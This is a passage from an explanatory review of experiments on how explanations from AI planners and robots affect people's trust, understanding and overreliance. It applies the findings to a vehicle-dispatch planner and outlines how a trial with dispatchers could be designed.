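The two-sensor explanation failed because only the camera could reveal gunmen, so people who doubted the camera still didn't know whether gunmen were inside. The microphone could pick up a hostile conversation, so people could compare its reports with the camera's. The confidence figure was similarly useful because it fell when the robot's sensors disagreed, and so tended to be lower when the robot was wrong.

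The table also allows a rough estimate of appropriate reliance. A second paper, which seems to report on much the same data, puts the robot's errors at 16.7% of its decisions, or one in six (Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*). Let a be the share of all decisions in which people followed a correct verdict, and b the share in which they followed a wrong one. There were only two options, so overruling a wrong verdict was always correct. This gives two equations:

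a + b = share of verdicts followed

a + (1/6 − b) = share of correct decisions

Solving them for each version of the faulty robot gives these results:

| What the faulty robot added | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensor readings | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Its confidence | 96% | 28% |

These are approximations, because they combine averages over many people and because a restarted mission sends people back to buildings they have already searched. But they suggest that people given the useful explanations followed the robot more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made about 83% of decisions correctly. People with no explanation did worse, and people with either of the useful explanations did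 better.

People's decisions became more discriminating with explanations, but their trust ratings did not show this. People who heard confidence statements rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 out of 7 and in the perfect robot at 6.18. From the ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that the explanations had fooled people into trusting a broken machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful.

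People who heard the confidence statements also rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions higher, at an average of 5.51 compared with 3.66 for those given only the verdict. Wang and colleagues find this concerning because a percentage contains no information about how the robot works. The participants could decide well without knowing that the camera was broken, but they could not have told anyone what to repair.

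Preferences don't predict this result either. The older probability method that came last in Nashed and colleagues' ranking was adapted from this team's approach. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks were very different. But a designer who chose explanations by popularity would probably have discarded one that works.

The experiment has weaknesses. Eighteen of the 220 people recruited left incomplete data, all of them in groups that received explanations. If people who disliked reading the messages gave up, the results would make the explanations look better than they are. Wang and colleagues also added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had shown almost no effect. The comparison group therefore came mostly or entirely from the earlier round.

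A confidence statement such as "I am 78% confident" may also prompt people to overrule a robot that is right. People followed the perfect robot's verdicts 93.4% of the time with no explanation and 87.8% of the time with confidence statements, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A confidence figure is useful only if it drops when the system is wrong. The share of repeated searches that agree would drop when two options are nearly tied, but not when the planner's model leaves out the bridge closure. To catch that error, the dispatcher needs information that can reveal it, such as a map of the route or a sentence that mentions the bridge.

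### Do comparisons make an explanation easier to use?

Theories of everyday explanation favour contrastive explanations because they can leave out everything the two options share. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether this saves effort in practice. Participants first memorised the rules of a player called Alice. They then saw a maze and predicted the next move of a program called Bob. A complete explanation gave Bob's rules as a small decision tree. A contrastive one gave Bob's move only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise indicated that Bob did the same as Alice.

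The researchers varied the size of both trees. A small tree had four or five end points and a large one nine or ten. They compared how long people took and how hard they found the task:

| Size of the two explanations | Time taken | Perceived difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
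| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both large | Complete faster | No significant difference |

The contrastive explanation never did significantly better, even when it was much shorter. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any row, and it was higher with the contrastive explanation only in the third, at 92% compared with 84%. With 51 people answering one question each per row, the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

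Narayanan and colleagues suspect that people found it tiring to keep Alice's rules in mind. All but one of the 51 participants could recall the rules when asked, so forgetting wasn't the problem. The researchers had excluded 36 of the original 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the 51 were probably better than average at this kind of task.

This result is evidence against one use of contrast, but it has little bearing on "Why not Red?" Alice was an unfamiliar policy that participants had to learn, whereas a dispatcher who asks about Red already has Red in mind, which is when contrast is supposed to save effort. The maze explanations also described what Bob does everywhere, while the dispatcher wants to know the reason for one choice. Sukkerd and colleagues' results favour contrast for explaining a single choice, but their study compared it with no explanation rather than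 with a complete one.

A program should show the dispatcher both plans side by side rather than give an answer such as "the same plan as this morning, except that Green takes the hospital", which forces the dispatcher to remember the morning's plan.

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which more than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with various automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust than explanations of why it had not done something else, though people given the second kind still performed adequately. The test favoured "why" explanations because it covered how the system works in general, and learning why one option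 was rejected in a particular case tells a person only about that case.

### Words or pictures?

Studies differ on whether text or pictures make better explanations. An and colleagues' respondents preferred text to a drawing of the search tree. In *Why?* (2021), a small study of a tool that shows an agent's behaviour visually, all ten participants preferred the pictures to a text version. One said the text "made no sense so I gave up." Neither result applies to text or pictures in general, because the drawing in the first study was a tree full of scores, which is a poor choice for beginners, and the text in the second was long and awkward.

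Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, measured performance as well. They gave people a delivery problem with a mistake in its description, such as the wrong starting place for a package or a missing rule about where aeroplanes can fly. Participants made a plan, then received an explanation that corrected the mistake. Afterwards they answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to repair their plan. Here are the results for the 169 people in the analysis:

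| | Pictures with text | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and that result needs some caution because the reported test lists 193 people instead of 169. The pictures seem to have improved understanding, but the study was too small to establish whether they helped people repair their plans. If the true rates were 70% and 63%, a study would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

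Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips in entering the plan. Whatever the cause, a test of understanding can't replace a test of what people do, because a dispatcher can also fully understand an explanation and then assign the passenger to the wrong vehicle.

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) shows the clearest conflict between preference and performance. In the study, 231 people each received the rules of a simulated self-driving car in one of four forms: a decision tree, one of two versions of plain text, or a short program of if-else statements. All four forms contained the same rules, so any difference had to come from the format. Participants predicted the car's next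 actions before and after receiving the explanation.

People rated the text as more usable than the tree but predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree. Their experience in computer science affected the results, as did whether the introductory video showed the car driving successfully or crashing. An earlier driving study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), also found that some people preferred a form of explanation that helped them less. It seems to come from the same line of research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

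A decision tree may suit this task because a reader can predict the car's next move by answering a few yes-or-no questions. With text, the reader has to find the relevant sentence first. This doesn't mean dispatchers should get decision trees. MCTS has no fixed set of rules to draw as a tree, and dispatchers rarely need to predict the planner's recommendation because it is already on the screen.

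### Why ratings mislead, and how explanations cause overreliance

Predicting a system's next action is a popular test of explanations because it has a right answer and is easy to score, but it is a substitute for the decision that matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared results from prediction tasks with results from tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Results from the first kind of task did not predict results from the second. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided either, even when the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions.

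This weakens the evidence from the maze and self-driving car studies, where people only made predictions. It affects the robot mission and package delivery studies less, because their participants had to judge or act on a recommendation that could be wrong.

Ratings can mislead because people judge an explanation by what they can see, such as its length, its fluency and whether it sounds reasonable. They usually can't see whether it accurately describes the search, which may be why the SameGame players found a deceptive explanation useful. People may also rate an explanation highly because it agrees with what they already thought, in which case it hasn't changed their decision.

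Overreliance begins in a similar way. Checking a reason takes effort, and being given one suggests that somebody or something has already checked it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues told people beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. The explanation led people to trust the aid more, even though it was unreliable. Wang and colleagues compare the explanation to an excuse. It made the errors seem understandable but didn't help people spot new ones.

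The same could happen in a dispatch office. Suppose the planner's screen always shows a note that traffic data may be out of date. The dispatcher reads it on the first day and feels that the planner is open about its limits. When Blue's route crosses the closed bridge three weeks later, the dispatcher has no reason from the note to check this particular route. A sentence such as "Blue reaches the passenger in nine minutes by the river bridge" lets the dispatcher check the route against the morning's road news.

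The successful explanations in these experiments all gave people a way to find faults in the recommendation. Sukkerd and colleagues gave people alternatives to evaluate for themselves, and Wang and colleagues gave them a second sensor's readings or a confidence figure that fell when the robot's assessment was less certain. An explanation that lists only the advantages of the planner's choice doesn't help people find faults, and it will probably make them more likely to accept good and bad recommendations alike.

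A designer can also overcorrect by attaching doubts to every recommendation. People will then start to overrule good recommendations, which in most offices are far more common than bad ones. Suppose the planner is right in 95 of 100 cases. If an explanation prevents two of the five mistakes but makes the dispatcher wrongly overrule three good recommendations, the office is worse off unless the two prevented mistakes are serious enough to outweigh the three new ones.

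### What about experts?

Most of these participants were online workers or volunteers who were new to the task. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach four leading chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and chooses its moves with MCTS.

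The team looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that separate the lines of play its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. The grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

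The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. It measured improvement by how often they agreed with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, where the program is stronger than any human, but it would be a poor measure in dispatching, because a dispatcher who learned to agree with the planner more often might also agree when the bridge is closed.

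Still, the study suggests using explanations in training, which the others don't cover. The grandmasters learned from worked examples at leisure and could later apply what they learned without help. A dispatch office could similarly collect cases in which the planner's surprising choice held up in a much longer search, and go through them in training. A dispatcher who had seen ten cases of Red being held back for the clinic might not need to ask about the next one while a passenger waits on the phone.

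At least one neighbouring field has little evidence from people who use planners at work. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, found almost no research on explaining policies to decision-makers. More than half of the articles it covered had not tested their policies empirically. Practitioners compared explanations in the LogiEx studies, but the studies measured which explanations they preferred, not whether they decided better.

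A useful trial with dispatchers would have to include faulty recommendations, since nobody can measure overreliance on a planner that is always right. Researchers could create them by leaving a road closure out of the planner's model and telling the dispatcher about it separately. They should judge each decision by what was knowable at the time, for example by comparing it with the result of a very long search that includes the closure. They would then count how often dispatchers followed good recommendations and, separately, bad ones, as in the calculation for the faulty robot.

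Such a trial need not be enormous if the effect is large. Suppose explanations reduced the rate at which dispatchers follow bad recommendations from 57% to 33%, roughly the effect of the three sensor readings. The researchers would need about 65 bad recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting that reduction. If one recommendation in six were bad, they would need about 400 decisions per group, or 40 from each of ten dispatchers, and somewhat more because one person's decisions resemble each other. At a more realistic rate of one in twenty, they would need about 1,300 decisions per group. The lower rate would also make the test fairer, because people who expect the planner to be right are less likely to check its reasons.
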